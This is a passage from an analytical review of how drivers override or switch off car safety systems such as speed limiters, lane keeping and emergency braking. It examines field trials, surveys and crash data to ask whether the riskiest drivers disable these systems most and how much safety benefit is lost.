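The evidence on motor vehicles is less settled. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a 2023 Israeli study, describes the earlier literature as mixed and cites research in which motorcyclists with helmets tended to speed. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024) point out that researchers studying this system, which helps stop a car from skidding, had not considered whether safer drivers being the ones to buy it, or gradual changes in driving, might distort the measured benefit.

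Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, make a broader criticism. The chance of dying on the road is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance that the crash is fatal, and crash tests and police reports give information only about the chance that a crash is fatal. If a belt makes a crash 45% less likely to kill but its wearer has 10% more crashes, the risk of death falls by 39.5% (1 − 0.55 × 1.10) rather than 45%, and no study limited to crashes can detect the difference. Maheshri and Winston also object to Evans's method of comparing belted and unbelted people in the same car, because it includes only people who travel with someone whose belt habits differ from theirs. They cite their own earlier work, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes.

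Maheshri and Winston go too far, in the case of belts, when they conclude that studies of crashes are of almost no use for policy. An estimate of how well belts work in a crash becomes useful when combined with separate evidence on how many people wear them and how total deaths change. Evans and Dee used this combination to judge whether compensation was needed as an explanation. Maheshri and Winston regard data on whole states or regions as the most credible source. Cohen and Einav used such data and found that higher belt use saves lives overall, with no clear harm to people outside the car.

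## Speed limiters that drivers can override

Speed limiters allow a more direct test of selective override than seat belts do. Seat-belt researchers had to infer unbelted drivers' risk from police and crash records, whereas a car can record how fast its driver goes while the limiter is disconnected, and later record when the driver overrides it. The main trials measured speeding rather than crashes, so they give only indirect evidence of changes in harm.

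### How speed limiters intervene

An ISA system finds the local speed limit from a digital map and the car's GPS position, from a camera that reads road signs, or from both. When the driver exceeds the limit, an advisory system only warns, with a light, a sound or a vibration. *ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) describes two stronger kinds that European law permits: a supportive accelerator pedal, which pushes back against the driver's foot, and a speed limiter, which reduces power to the engine. The driver can override either one by pressing the pedal harder or pushing a button. A non-overridable system does not allow this, except perhaps in an emergency. Jamson notes that the usual forecast of about 30% fewer crashes with ISA assumes that drivers cannot reject it.

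*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes how an overridable limiter worked in a series of British trials. A computer sat between the accelerator pedal and the engine. Once the car came within 10% of the speed limit, the computer calculated how much throttle would hold it at the limit, and sent the engine either that amount or the amount the driver was asking for, whichever was smaller. If the car went more than 2% over the limit, the computer applied the brakes. If the driver kept pressing well beyond the permitted throttle, the pedal vibrated.

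The driver could go faster by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The limiter came back on when the driver pressed a green button or the car dropped below the speed limit. In Jamson's studies, drivers accepted or rejected the limiter each time the speed limit changed, and slowing down after a rejection did not turn it back on.

The British drivers overrode the limiter for about 9% of the distance they drove with it, whereas Jamson's road drivers had it turned off about 40% of the time, mostly while driving below the limit anyway. Much of this gap probably comes from the automatic reset rather than from differences between the drivers.

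### Jamson's eighteen drivers

Besides the eight people who drove on real roads, Jamson tested ten others in a driving simulator. Everyone first drove the route without a limiter. The simulator group then drove it three more times, and the road group two more times, with the limiter available. For each person, Jamson compared the share of time spent at least 10% over the speed limit with the share of time the limiter was on.

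On the road, the correlation between drivers' speed and their use of the limiter was −0.43, where −1 would mean that the fastest drivers always used it least. In the simulator, the correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero.

Jamson marks the road result as statistically significant, but the correlation is too weak for that with only eight drivers. Jamson describes averaging each driver's use of the limiter over the drives, which leaves eight pairs of values. With eight pairs, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level, or 0.64 in a test for an effect only in the predicted direction. The result would just reach significance in a one-directional test if the two drives were counted separately, making sixteen pairs. The simulator results show the same discrepancy, since Jamson marks a correlation of −0.46 as significant there, which is also too weak with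 ten drivers.

The paper does not mention pooling, so this is a guess. If it is right, the calculation overstates the evidence, because two drives by the same person are not independent. With eight independent drivers, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.4. The road study therefore suggests, but cannot establish, that faster drivers use a limiter less. The simulator result doesn't contradict this.

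There may also be a real difference between the two settings. The simulated traffic kept to the speed limit, so nobody pressured the driver to go faster. Simulator drivers' use of the limiter also typically varied by 40 percentage points from one drive to the next. Drivers on the road were more consistent, though almost all used it less on the second occasion.

Speeding fell on some roads despite the overrides. On urban roads with a 48 km/h limit, the share of time the road group spent at least 10% over the limit fell from 18% to about 13%. On the rural stretch where the group mostly turned the limiter off, the share stayed at about 38%. The group always drove without the limiter first, so familiarity with the route could have affected these comparisons.

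### Six months with an overridable limiter

The British trials were far larger. Lai and colleagues lent twenty identical cars to four successive groups of drivers in and around Leeds and Leicestershire. Half were private motorists and half drove for work. Each drove for one month with the limiter off, four months with it on and another month with it off. The analysis covers 79 drivers and 570,660 km.

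| Speed limit | Distance with limiter overridden | Distance over the limit, first month (off) | Distance over the limit, four months (on) | Distance over the limit, last month (off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 8.1% | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| 40 mph | 7.7% | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% |
| 50 mph | 7.0% | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| 60 mph | 1.3% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 70 mph | 16.3% | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% |

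The figures for the four months with the limiter on include the distance driven while it was overridden, so they show the gain that remained despite the overrides. Speeding fell significantly on every type of road in the table except those with a 60 mph limit, which are mostly winding country roads where few people can speed. Speeding returned to about its old level in the last month, so it is unlikely that drivers were just becoming more careful over time.

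On 30 mph roads, the share of distance driven over the speed limit fell only from 39.5% to 35.0%, partly for a technical reason. The engineers gave the limiter some tolerance so that cars could reach the speed limit uphill, which also let them go slightly over it on flat ground. Drivers also stopped checking the speedometer and relied on the pedal. They overrode the limiter for only 8% of the distance, so at least three quarters of the remaining speeding happened with the limiter working. Much of it was only just over the limit.

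The benefit is clearer in the fastest driving. The speed that drivers exceeded for only 15% of the distance fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph on 30 mph roads and from 78.0 to 73.7 mph on 70 mph roads.

### Overrides happen when drivers want to speed

How much of the safety gain is lost depends on how much of their usual speeding drivers kept up by overriding the limiter. The override rate of 16% on 70 mph roads, which are mainly motorways, suggests a modest loss but is not enough to establish it.

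The limiter came back on when a car dropped below the speed limit, so nearly all of the overridden distance should have been above the speed limit. On 70 mph roads, drivers sped for 31% of their distance without the limiter, and they overrode it for 16% of their distance when they had it. If they would have sped on that 16% anyway, overrides covered roughly half of the driving on which the limiter could have helped. The same calculation gives about a fifth on 30 mph roads.

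These fractions estimate L, the share of the full-use gain that overrides remove, assuming the limiter would have worked as well where drivers overrode it as it did elsewhere. They are approximate, partly because the speeding figures are averages across drivers while the override rates are totals over all distance. They also treat driving at 71 mph as being as harmful as driving at 90 mph. Drivers who want to go fastest have the most reason to override, so the safety loss on motorways could well be more than half.

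The loss could also grow with time. Lai and colleagues grouped drivers by the total distance they covered, to keep the same people in each comparison, and found that drivers overrode the limiter more often as they gained experience. The rate did not level off within the four months.

### Which drivers overrode the limiter

Lai and colleagues also compared override rates across several groups of drivers.

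| Group | Overridden distance, 30 mph roads | Overridden distance, 70 mph roads |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.3% | 18.3% |
| Women | 6.6% | 12.9% |
| Younger (under 40) | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Older (40 to 60) | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Intended to speed | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Did not intend to speed | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Private motorists | 10.6% | 13.8% |
| Drove for work | 5.5% | 19.6% |

Men and younger drivers overrode more on both types of road. Intention to speed, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire before the trial, was related to overriding on motorways but not in towns. The "intenders" were the half of the group with the higher scores. The questionnaire answers explained only 11% of the variation in how much people sped, so the two halves probably differed less in risk than the label suggests.

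Differences of this size between people add little to the loss. If the intenders were three times as dangerous per kilometre on 70 mph roads as the other drivers, the risk-weighted override rate would be 18.3%, given the distances the two groups drove, compared with an ordinary rate of 16.3%. The two rates are close because both groups were large and both used the limiter most of the time. In this trial, the choice of when to override seems to have mattered much more than the difference between the two groups.

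The intenders still benefited. Lai and colleagues report that the limiter appeared equally effective for both groups in reducing the distance they drove over the speed limit, with statistically significant reductions for each group on 30, 40 and 70 mph roads. Younger drivers overrode the limiter about one and a half times as much as older ones, but their reductions were significant on four types of road, compared with two for older drivers. Lai and colleagues took this to mean that the limiter worked better for younger drivers, but a difference in statistical significance does not show that one reduction was larger than the other.

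People who override the limiter more can still gain as much from it. For example, a fast driver might normally speed for 40% of the distance and override the limiter for half of that, while a careful driver might normally speed for 10% and never override. If the limiter stops all other speeding, the fast driver's speeding falls by 20 percentage points, which is half of the possible reduction but still twice the careful driver's 10.

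Lai and colleagues conclude that there was a "general tendency for those who need it most to use it least". This is fair for men, young drivers and motorway driving, but the comparison of intenders with other drivers on 30 mph roads does not support it. The trials could not test the most dangerous drivers. The researchers turned away anyone with a conviction for an offence such as drink-driving, or with more than two accidents in the previous three years, to reduce the chance of a serious incident. All participants had also volunteered to drive a car with a speed limiter. A small group of reckless drivers who override the limiter all the time could therefore exist without appearing in these figures.

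The trials gave little sign of risk compensation. The limiter strongly reduced speeding without changing how fast people drove below the limit. Sudden, severe braking, a possible sign of a near miss, occurred 19 times in about 308,000 km with the limiter and 24 times in about 243,000 km without it. The rate was lower with the limiter, but chance could easily explain a difference between such small counts. Participants felt less safe with the limiter when overtaking or driving in fast traffic, which gave them a reason other than recklessness to override it.

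### New York's 15-second override

New York City has tried a much stricter override on its own vehicles. In *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) studied a limiter that stopped a vehicle from accelerating once it was 11 mph over the speed limit, but did not apply the brakes. Drivers could not switch the limiter off, but a dashboard button suspended it for 15 seconds, for use in an emergency or when merging onto a highway.

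The evaluation compared 270 vehicles that had the limiter with 270 that did not, matched as closely as possible by make, model, year and the city agency that used them. Yahoodik and colleagues compared the 60 days before the limiters came on with the 60 days after. To keep traffic jams from diluting the results, they looked only at driving within 5 mph of the speed limit or above it, when the driver presumably had a chance to speed. This was about a fifth of all recorded driving time.

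Within that time, severe speeding, meaning more than 11 mph over the limit, fell from 3.17% to 1.14% in the vehicles with limiters, a drop of 64%. In the control vehicles it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. If the vehicles with limiters would have followed the same trend without them, the limiters cut severe speeding by about 67%. The effect was smallest on 25 mph roads, at about 50%, and largest on 50 mph roads, at 82%.

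Yahoodik and colleagues do not report how often drivers pressed the override button. Some of the remaining severe speeding had other causes, since a vehicle could also exceed the threshold while rolling downhill or entering a zone with a lower limit. Even if overrides caused all of it, they erased no more than 36% of the available gain. That is less than the rough estimate of half for British motorways, although the British figure covers all speeding, not just severe speeding.

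The override was strict, but the speeding threshold was lenient. A driver could go 36 mph in a 25 mph zone without any intervention, and the amount of speeding by less than 11 mph did not change. The city chose this setting for most of the driving to help employees get used to the system, then lowered the threshold to 10 mph over the limit to help drivers avoid speed-camera tickets.

By October 2024 the city had fitted 500 vehicles, which had covered 2.9 million miles with the limiter on. It planned to fit up to 1,600 more using a federal grant.

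### Vehicles with a history of speeding

The city also fitted limiters to vehicles with many speed-camera tickets or many speeding alerts from their tracking devices. Yahoodik and colleagues compared the 30 days before the limiters came on with the 30 days after in 130 of these vehicles. Severe speeding fell by 49%, which they describe as similar to the effect in the main group, where it fell by 64%.

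"Similar" is generous if it refers to the percentage reduction, since severe speeding fell by 49% in the vehicles with a history of speeding and by 64% in the main group. The word may be reasonable if it refers to the amount of speeding prevented. Severe speeding fell by about two percentage points in the main group, and a 49% drop is larger than that for any group that starts above about 4.1%. Vehicles chosen for their speeding probably did start higher. Either way, the group that most needed the limiter seems to have benefited a great deal.

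However, the evidence for this group is much weaker than for the main one, and Yahoodik and colleagues call it preliminary. There were no control vehicles, so a change in traffic between July and August could have contributed. *Regression to the mean* may also have contributed, because a vehicle selected for speeding has often had an unusually bad period and tends to speed less in the next one even without intervention. The size of this effect depends on when the speeding that led to selection took place. Selection based on old camera tickets would have little effect on the comparison, but selection based on alerts from the month before installation could make the limiter look more effective than it was. Alerts alone led to the selection of 84 of the 130 vehicles.

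The city also chose vehicles rather than individual drivers. If several employees share a car, one of them may have received all its tickets, and someone else may be driving it after the limiter is installed. The result therefore does not show how much any individual habitual speeder slowed down.

Another analysis in the same evaluation has a similar problem. Yahoodik and colleagues scored each vehicle for severe speeding and split each group into a better and a worse half, based on scores from before the limiter came on. In the main group, 109 of the 115 vehicles in the worse half improved, compared with 89 of the 116 in the better half. Among the vehicles with a history of speeding, 59 of the 61 in the worse half improved, compared with 41 of the 61 in the better half. These figures don't show how much the vehicles improved. Some of the difference would have appeared without any limiter,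 because the vehicles with the worst initial scores had the most room to improve and were the most likely to have sped more than usual during that period.

### Wrong speed limits and European use

Overriding a limiter can also be appropriate, such as when it holds a vehicle to the wrong speed limit. This sometimes happened in New York, where fast main roads run beside or above slow local streets and GPS cannot always tell which one a vehicle is on. Staff had to correct the map by hand so that drivers would not need the override button.

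The same errors can distort the measurement of speeding. The city's tracking system sometimes assigned the limit of a side street to a vehicle on a faster road, so legal driving looked like speeding. Yahoodik and colleagues corrected this with the city's map of speed limits before calculating their results. Without such a correction, evaluators could mistake appropriate overrides for dangerous ones.

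Europe has gone furthest in adopting intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union must have it, but the system only has to warn the driver, who can turn it off until the next time the car starts. Yahoodik and colleagues cite PROSPER, an EU-funded project that forecast the effect of ISA in six countries. It predicted 19% to 28% fewer road deaths if adoption were left to the market, and 26% to 50% fewer if regulation required ISA. The gap between these forecasts reflects how many cars would have ISA as well as which drivers would choose it, so it does not measure the effect of driver self-selection alone.

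London has used a stronger version on its buses, a limiter that acts on the vehicle's speed. By August 2024, about 4,500 buses, half the fleet, had one. According to Transport for London figures quoted by Yahoodik and colleagues, the share of time buses spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.9% to 1.0% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on another. Bus drivers, like New York's city employees, work for an employer who can check what they do, so private motorists with a similar limiter might not comply as well.

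### What frequent speeders say they would do

In 2023 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed 1,802 drivers in the United States about ISA. Reagan and Cicchino randomly assigned each person a description of one system: a warning, a pedal that pushes back or a speed limiter. In every description, drivers could switch the system off, but it would come back on at the start of the next trip, as in Europe. Of those assigned the warning, 61% said they would keep it on, compared with 48% for the pedal and 45% for the limiter.

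Reagan and Cicchino classed people as frequent, occasional or rare speeders based on how they said they drove. These labels seem to reflect real behaviour, since 26% of frequent speeders reported a speeding ticket in the past year, compared with 4% of rare speeders. Frequent speeders were 21% less likely than rare speeders to find ISA acceptable, but just as likely to say they would leave it on (relative likelihood 1.00, margin of error 0.84 to 1.21). Occasional speeders were 18% less likely than rare speeders to say they would leave it on.

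This result is weaker evidence against selective override than it appears, because the comparison adjusts for people's other opinions, including how useful and effective they think ISA is. A low opinion of the system may be why a fast driver would switch it off. The result means that frequent speeders would be as likely to keep ISA on as rare speeders with the same opinions of it, not that the two groups as a whole would behave alike. The distinction probably matters, because people in the British trials who intended to speed rated the limiter less useful and less satisfying than other drivers did.

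Drivers can also leave a system on without obeying it. Of the people who heard about the pedal, 46% said they would override it frequently, as did 49% of those who heard about the limiter. But most of them had probably never used the device, and British drivers who drove with a limiter for four months overrode it for a small share of their distance.

The limiter was more popular with a more lenient threshold. Of those who heard about it, 25% would accept one that acted at 1 to 2 mph over the speed limit, while 54% would accept one that acted at 10 mph over. But a lenient threshold lets more speeding continue, since New York's limiter left speeding below its threshold unchanged.

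## Lane keeping, emergency braking and partial automation

Drivers override a speed limiter mainly because they want to go faster. Almost nobody wants to drift out of a lane or hit the car ahead, so the drivers who need lane keeping and emergency braking should resist them less. Many still switch lane keeping off, often because it intervenes when they have made no mistake. Fewer switch off emergency braking, which intervenes less often.

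### What the systems do and how drivers switch them off

*Automatic emergency braking* uses radar, a camera or both to detect a vehicle ahead. It warns the driver, then brakes if a crash is imminent. *Lane departure warning* beeps or vibrates when the car leaves its lane without a turn signal. *Lane keeping assist*, which American researchers often call lane departure prevention, also guides the car back into its lane by steering or by braking lightly on one side. *Partial automation* combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with continuous steering that holds the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over.

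Drivers can turn lane keeping off with one button in some cars, but have to go through several steps in a settings menu in others. Many American cars keep the driver's setting until someone changes it, so a single decision can disable the system for years.

*Observing user perception and usage of ADAS from a survey in Italy* (Carboni, Deflorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a European law that requires emergency braking and emergency lane keeping in models approved since 2022 and in all cars registered since July 2024. The driver can switch each system off only through a sequence of actions, and both come back on at the next start.

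### Settings in cars at dealerships

In 2016, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked the settings of cars that owners had brought in for service near Washington, DC. Lane systems were on in 51% of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018, *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*). Front crash prevention, which warns of a collision and in some cars also brakes automatically, was on in 93% of the vehicles in which the researchers checked it.

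The design of a lane system affected whether drivers left it on. According to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), 54% of vibrating warnings were on, compared with 46% of beeping ones. Most systems had an off button, but turning off the Volvo XC90's took several steps in a menu, and 86% of XC90 owners had left lane keeping on.

IIHS repeated the exercise in 2023 with newer cars from six manufacturers. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that lane systems were on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles. Part of the increase comes from the sample, because about two thirds of the vehicles were Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners seldom turn lane systems off. But use also rose among Fords, Hondas and Volvos individually, and stayed close to 100% among Mazdas.

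The systems had improved by 2023, when 99% of the cars could steer themselves back into the lane, up from 44% in 2016, and most manufacturers had replaced beeps with vibration. Lane systems controlled through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those controlled by a button, after adjustment for manufacturer and other differences.

The 87% includes cars whose drivers had kept the warning on but turned off the steering. Lane keeping was set to steer in only 76% of the cars that had it, so the override rate for that function was about 24%. The rate weighted by miles driven was probably a little higher, because cars with higher mileage were slightly more likely to have the system off than other cars of the same age.

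Emergency braking was on in 93% of 293 vehicles. The sample is small because most of the cars either did not let drivers turn it off or turned it back on at every start. The 7% override rate therefore applies only to the minority that allow a lasting override, and the rate across all cars with emergency braking is presumably lower. One model in that minority, the Ford F-150 pickup, lets owners disable emergency braking in case they fit something like a snow plough to the front. It was off in 14% of the F-150s.

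### What drivers say in surveys

Surveys often give higher figures. In a January 2025 poll for the British consumer group Which?, weighted to represent the country, 54% of 1,561 car owners said they turned off at least one of five assistance systems at least some of the time. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) summarises a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 truck drivers, in which 59% did not use their systems continuously but fewer than one in five switched them off frequently.

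MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) reports a larger survey for FIA Region I, which represents European motoring clubs. The survey collected almost 13,500 responses, and those from Germany, Austria, Denmark and Switzerland heavily influence the results.

In Australia, the insurer AAMI found that one in five drivers had disabled a safety feature. Suncorp's *New AAMI Crash Index research shows one in five drivers disabled their car's safety features* reports that 45% of those drivers had turned off or turned down lane systems and 16% emergency braking, or about 9% and 3% of all the drivers. Smy's *Australian drivers are turning off "annoying" safety systems, study shows* mistakenly applies the 16% to Australian drivers in general. It also gives the sample as more than 480,000 insurance claimants, which may be the number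 of claims AAMI examined rather than the number of people who answered the questions about safety features.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Lane keeping | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, British car owners | Switched off at least some of the time | 42% | 34% |
| ETSC, German survey of truck drivers | Turned off by the driver | 56% | 5% |
| MdynamiX, European drivers | Actively switched off | 30.7% | No figure |
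| Suncorp, Australian drivers | Ever disabled or turned down, recalculated for all drivers | about 9% | about 3% |

None of these figures is an override rate, because a driver who once turned lane keeping off to get through roadworks counts the same as one who turns it off on every trip. If the 34% of British owners who sometimes switch off emergency braking do so on one trip in ten, the override rate is 3.4% of trips, which would be compatible with the low rates that IIHS observed. If they do so on every trip, the rate is 34%, and the survey data fit both cases.

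The dealership figures come closer to an override rate, because a setting that persists from trip to trip applies to most of a car's driving. But they would not include drivers who turn a system off for one difficult stretch of road and then back on. They are also harder to collect in Europe, where the rule turns emergency braking and emergency lane keeping back on at each start, so an inspector who started a car would find both on even if its owner usually turned them off.

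### What crashed cars reveal about selection

Hardly any published research links drivers' crashes, traffic violations or telematics scores (ratings of driving based on data from the car) to whether these systems were on. One exception is *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, by Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt, which uses the event data recorders in Hondas. Since the 2016 models, these have stored whether each system was on in the five seconds before a crash. The study examined 150 Hondas from a US government sample of crashes between 2017 and 2021 serious enough for a car to need towing. Emergency braking was on in 149 of them, but lane departure warning and lane keeping were off in 77, or 51%.

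The share of crashed cars with a system off is a rough estimate of L, the share of the full-use gain that overrides remove. This is because a sample of crashed cars is already weighted by risk: a driver who is three times as likely to crash is three times as likely to be in the sample.

For emergency braking in Hondas, that estimate is below 1%, though allowing for chance, it could be as high as about 4%. For lane systems it is 51%, give or take about eight points. Both estimates are slightly too high in principle, because a working system keeps some of its users out of the sample. They also count crashes of every kind, although L should ideally reflect only the risk of crashes that each system addresses.

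The estimated crash risk of drivers who switch off lane systems depends on how many Hondas in ordinary use had them off. If the share was 49%, as it was across all makes in 2016, these drivers were about 1.1 times as likely to crash as the others, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 1.5. An earlier IIHS check of 184 Hondas at dealerships found lane departure warning off in two thirds. At that share, drivers who switched it off would have crashed only about half as often as the rest. The first comparison is probably fairer, because the older Hondas had a less popular kind of system that only gave warnings. Neither comparison shows that drivers who switched the systems off were much riskier. About half of the potential gain was lost because so many people turned the lane systems off, whether or not they were worse drivers.

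Drivers' age and sex also give little sign of strong selection. Wiacek and colleagues found no clear difference in either between drivers with their lane systems on and those with them off, and Cox and colleagues found none in their much larger sample. Young men crash more than other drivers, so strong selection would probably have produced some difference.

Cox and colleagues found that cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have the speed warning on too. Some owners evidently turn off several systems at once. They may drive fast and dislike interference, or they may just dislike alerts.

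### Why drivers switch the systems off

Of the Australian drivers who had disabled a feature, 69% said they did so because the features were annoying, distracting or too sensitive, 23% because they didn't need them and 13% because they didn't trust them. In the German survey, 53% of truck drivers found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, and about a third had received no instruction in how to use the systems.

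Carboni and colleagues analysed an Italian survey of 9,078 people, mostly older men with an interest in cars. Among the 394 who deliberately switched off emergency braking, 58% wanted full control of the car and 33% complained of false alarms. Those who turned off speed assistance tended to believe they could obey the speed limit without help. Such self-confidence could lead to selective override if it is misplaced, as it was among the overconfident participants in Caplin and colleagues' experiment.

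Annoyance can also affect which drivers silence lane warnings. The warnings go off when a driver changes lanes without signalling, which Cox and colleagues describe as common. Drivers who rarely signal hear more warnings, so they have more reason to silence them. Most of these warnings are unnecessary, because the driver meant to change lanes, but drivers who rarely signal may also be less careful in other ways.

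Some overrides are appropriate. The consumer group Which? describes a 75-year-old woman whose car tried to steer her back when she crossed the centre line to get past parked cars in Greater Manchester. On such a street, lane keeping may add more danger than it removes, and switching it off there reduces safety only if the driver leaves it off afterwards. The European reset limits that risk to the rest of the trip, whereas an American car that keeps its settings could go without lane keeping for months.

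Lane keeping also works worst in some of the conditions where it could help most. Drivers in MdynamiX's survey were especially dissatisfied with it on country roads and in bad weather, where MdynamiX expects it to improve safety most. If they switch it off in those conditions, the share of the safety benefit they lose will be larger than the share of time it is off.

### Crash rates of equipped cars

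Most studies of these systems compare cars that have them with cars that do not, so their results measure realised gains, including the effects of overrides. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) lists the lack of data on whether a system was on as a limitation. This limits what the study can show about how well a system works when it is on.

PARTS usually measures the effect of emergency braking by comparing how often cars hit the one in front with how often they are hit from behind. Emergency braking should reduce the first kind of crash but have little effect on the second, so the number of times equipped cars are struck indicates how much they are driven in traffic. If unequipped cars strike another car 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and equipped cars strike only 51 times for every 100, emergency braking has cut the first kind of crash by 49%.

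That is also the actual result for 2015–2023 models. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports a reduction of up to 52% in newer cars. NHTSA's *PARTS*, a summary of the partnership's work, reports a 55% reduction in rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries. When analysts measured exposure by recorded mileage instead of struck cars, the reduction in all rear-end crashes was 50%, compared with 48% by the usual method.

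Overrides seem to erase very little of this reduction. If L is at most 4%, as among the crashed Hondas, a realised reduction of 49% implies that full use would give a reduction of at most about 51%.

The results by age support this. Drivers under 25 caused far more than their share of rear-end crashes, making up 24.3% of the drivers who hit another car from behind but only 11.7% of those who were hit. Emergency braking had its largest effect in this group, at 52.3%, compared with 35.3% among drivers aged 75 and over. If young drivers switched it off more than others, it should appear less effective in their cars. They could still be overriding it selectively if full use would bring an even larger benefit, but any such override has not stopped the highest-risk age group from benefiting.

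PARTS also found more equipped cars than expected in rear-end crashes on snow and ice, and suggests poor grip or sensor trouble as possible reasons. Drivers who turn off automatic braking in winter could produce the same pattern, and data that show only whether a car has the system cannot rule that out.

Lane keeping prevents a smaller share of the crashes it targets. American studies of lane departure warning and prevention mostly find reductions of 7% to 12%. Using data from 2016 to 2022, NHTSA estimates that models with lane keeping assist were 24% less likely to be involved in fatal crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road, though the margin of error runs from 2% to 42%.

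Overrides probably explain part of the difference between the two systems. If half of the lane systems in a study were off and both groups of drivers were equally risky, a realised reduction of 10% would imply a full-use reduction of 20%. At the 2023 override rate of 24%, the realised reduction would be about 15%. Designs that lead more people to leave lane keeping on could therefore prevent a substantial number of crashes without making the steering more effective.

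When a system is an optional extra, differences between buyers and other drivers can also bias these estimates. In *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates*, Cicchino (2018) found that cars with the warning had 18% fewer relevant crashes, but only 11% fewer after adjustment for driver demographics. Demographic differences thus accounted for more than a third of the apparent benefit, and the adjustment could not remove differences in habits between drivers of the same age and sex. This bias should be weaker for emergency braking in recent models, since nearly every new American car now has it.

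### Attention under partial automation

A driver using partial automation can become less safe without overriding it. The car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver still has to notice what it misses. Looking at a phone while the system is on is closer to risk compensation than to override, because the car's help makes inattention feel safe.

Wiacek and colleagues describe a crash in which a 2020 Honda Civic was travelling at 67 mph with adaptive cruise control and lane centring on when it approached a car that had stopped to turn left. Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated, possibly because the Civic was going faster than 62 mph, the highest speed at which the system is designed to detect stationary vehicles. The driver, whom investigators classed as distracted or inattentive, started to steer one second before the impact and braked half a second later.

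*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study for the AAA Foundation, used cameras and sensors to observe two groups of drivers in everyday traffic. The researchers followed one group, 30 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, for about a year. When these owners used both systems together, their odds of doing something other than driving were 50% higher than when they drove manually. Their odds of doing a task that took their eyes or hands away from driving were 80% higher, and they looked away more often and for longer.

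The other group, 120 people who each borrowed a car for four weeks, were instead more distracted when driving manually. The researchers suggest that these drivers were still learning what the cars could do and did not yet trust them, and that inattention develops later. That is plausible, but the groups also differed in other ways. The borrowers had received detailed training, while the owners had chosen to buy the technology and had no formal instruction.

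Greater distraction did not clearly lead to more danger. The owners' rate of crashes, near misses and similar events was no higher with the systems on, after the researchers adjusted for how much the owners used them. The borrowers' rate was significantly higher with the systems on, although they were less distracted then. Such events were not significantly more common in either group when drivers were doing other tasks. With only 54 events among the borrowers and 147 among the owners, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of distraction.

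Owners also sped less often with automation on. They were speeding in 11% of sampled moments, compared with 17.5% in similar conditions with it off. Borrowers sped slightly more with it on. Partial automation can therefore make driving safer in one respect while making drivers less attentive.

Later research mostly supports the finding about attention. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites four studies, including a month-long IIHS field trial, in which drivers did other tasks more often with partial automation than without it. Several studies also found that drivers looked away from the road more.

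Comparisons with manual driving have the same weakness as Tesla's collision rates, because drivers choose when to use the system. For *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) interviewed 35 Americans who had used these systems for more than six months. The drivers often turned them off in places like construction zones and streets full of pedestrians, because they did not trust the systems to detect hazards or felt responsible for what happened. These overrides are often sensible, but they leave the systems with the easier driving, which may also help explain why drivers feel able to look away.

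### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Cicchino tested whether partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking and lane keeping already prevent. The study used police-reported crashes in 17 American states between 2013 and 2022 to estimate crash rates per mile for BMWs and the Nissan Rogue. As in the PARTS studies, Cicchino knew which cars had partial automation but not whether it was on.

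BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on freeways than those with only lane departure warning and prevention, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The Rogue's results looked better at first. Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation and its steering works only when the car is following another vehicle.

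| Rogues with partial automation, compared with Rogues that had only crash-avoidance systems | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% fewer (margin 0% to 45%) | 43% fewer (20% to 59%) |
| Lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer (0% to 44%) | 31% fewer (7% to 49%) |

The apparent benefit was at least as large on the slow roads. Partial automation is very unlikely to have caused it there, so something else about these cars or their owners probably did. The owners had chosen an optional system and may have been more careful drivers. Better headlights could also have contributed, since the difference in lane-departure crashes on freeways was larger in the dark.

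If the slow-road difference reflects only differences between owners, it can serve as a baseline. Rogues with partial automation had 0.57 times the rear-end crash rate of the others on slow roads and 0.74 times on freeways, so their freeway rate was about 30% higher relative to that baseline (0.74/0.57 ≈ 1.30). This does not prove harm, because the uncertainty range includes a modest benefit. People who buy partial automation may also do more of their driving on freeways, which would make their freeway crash rate look too high because Cicchino could not separate mileage by type of road.

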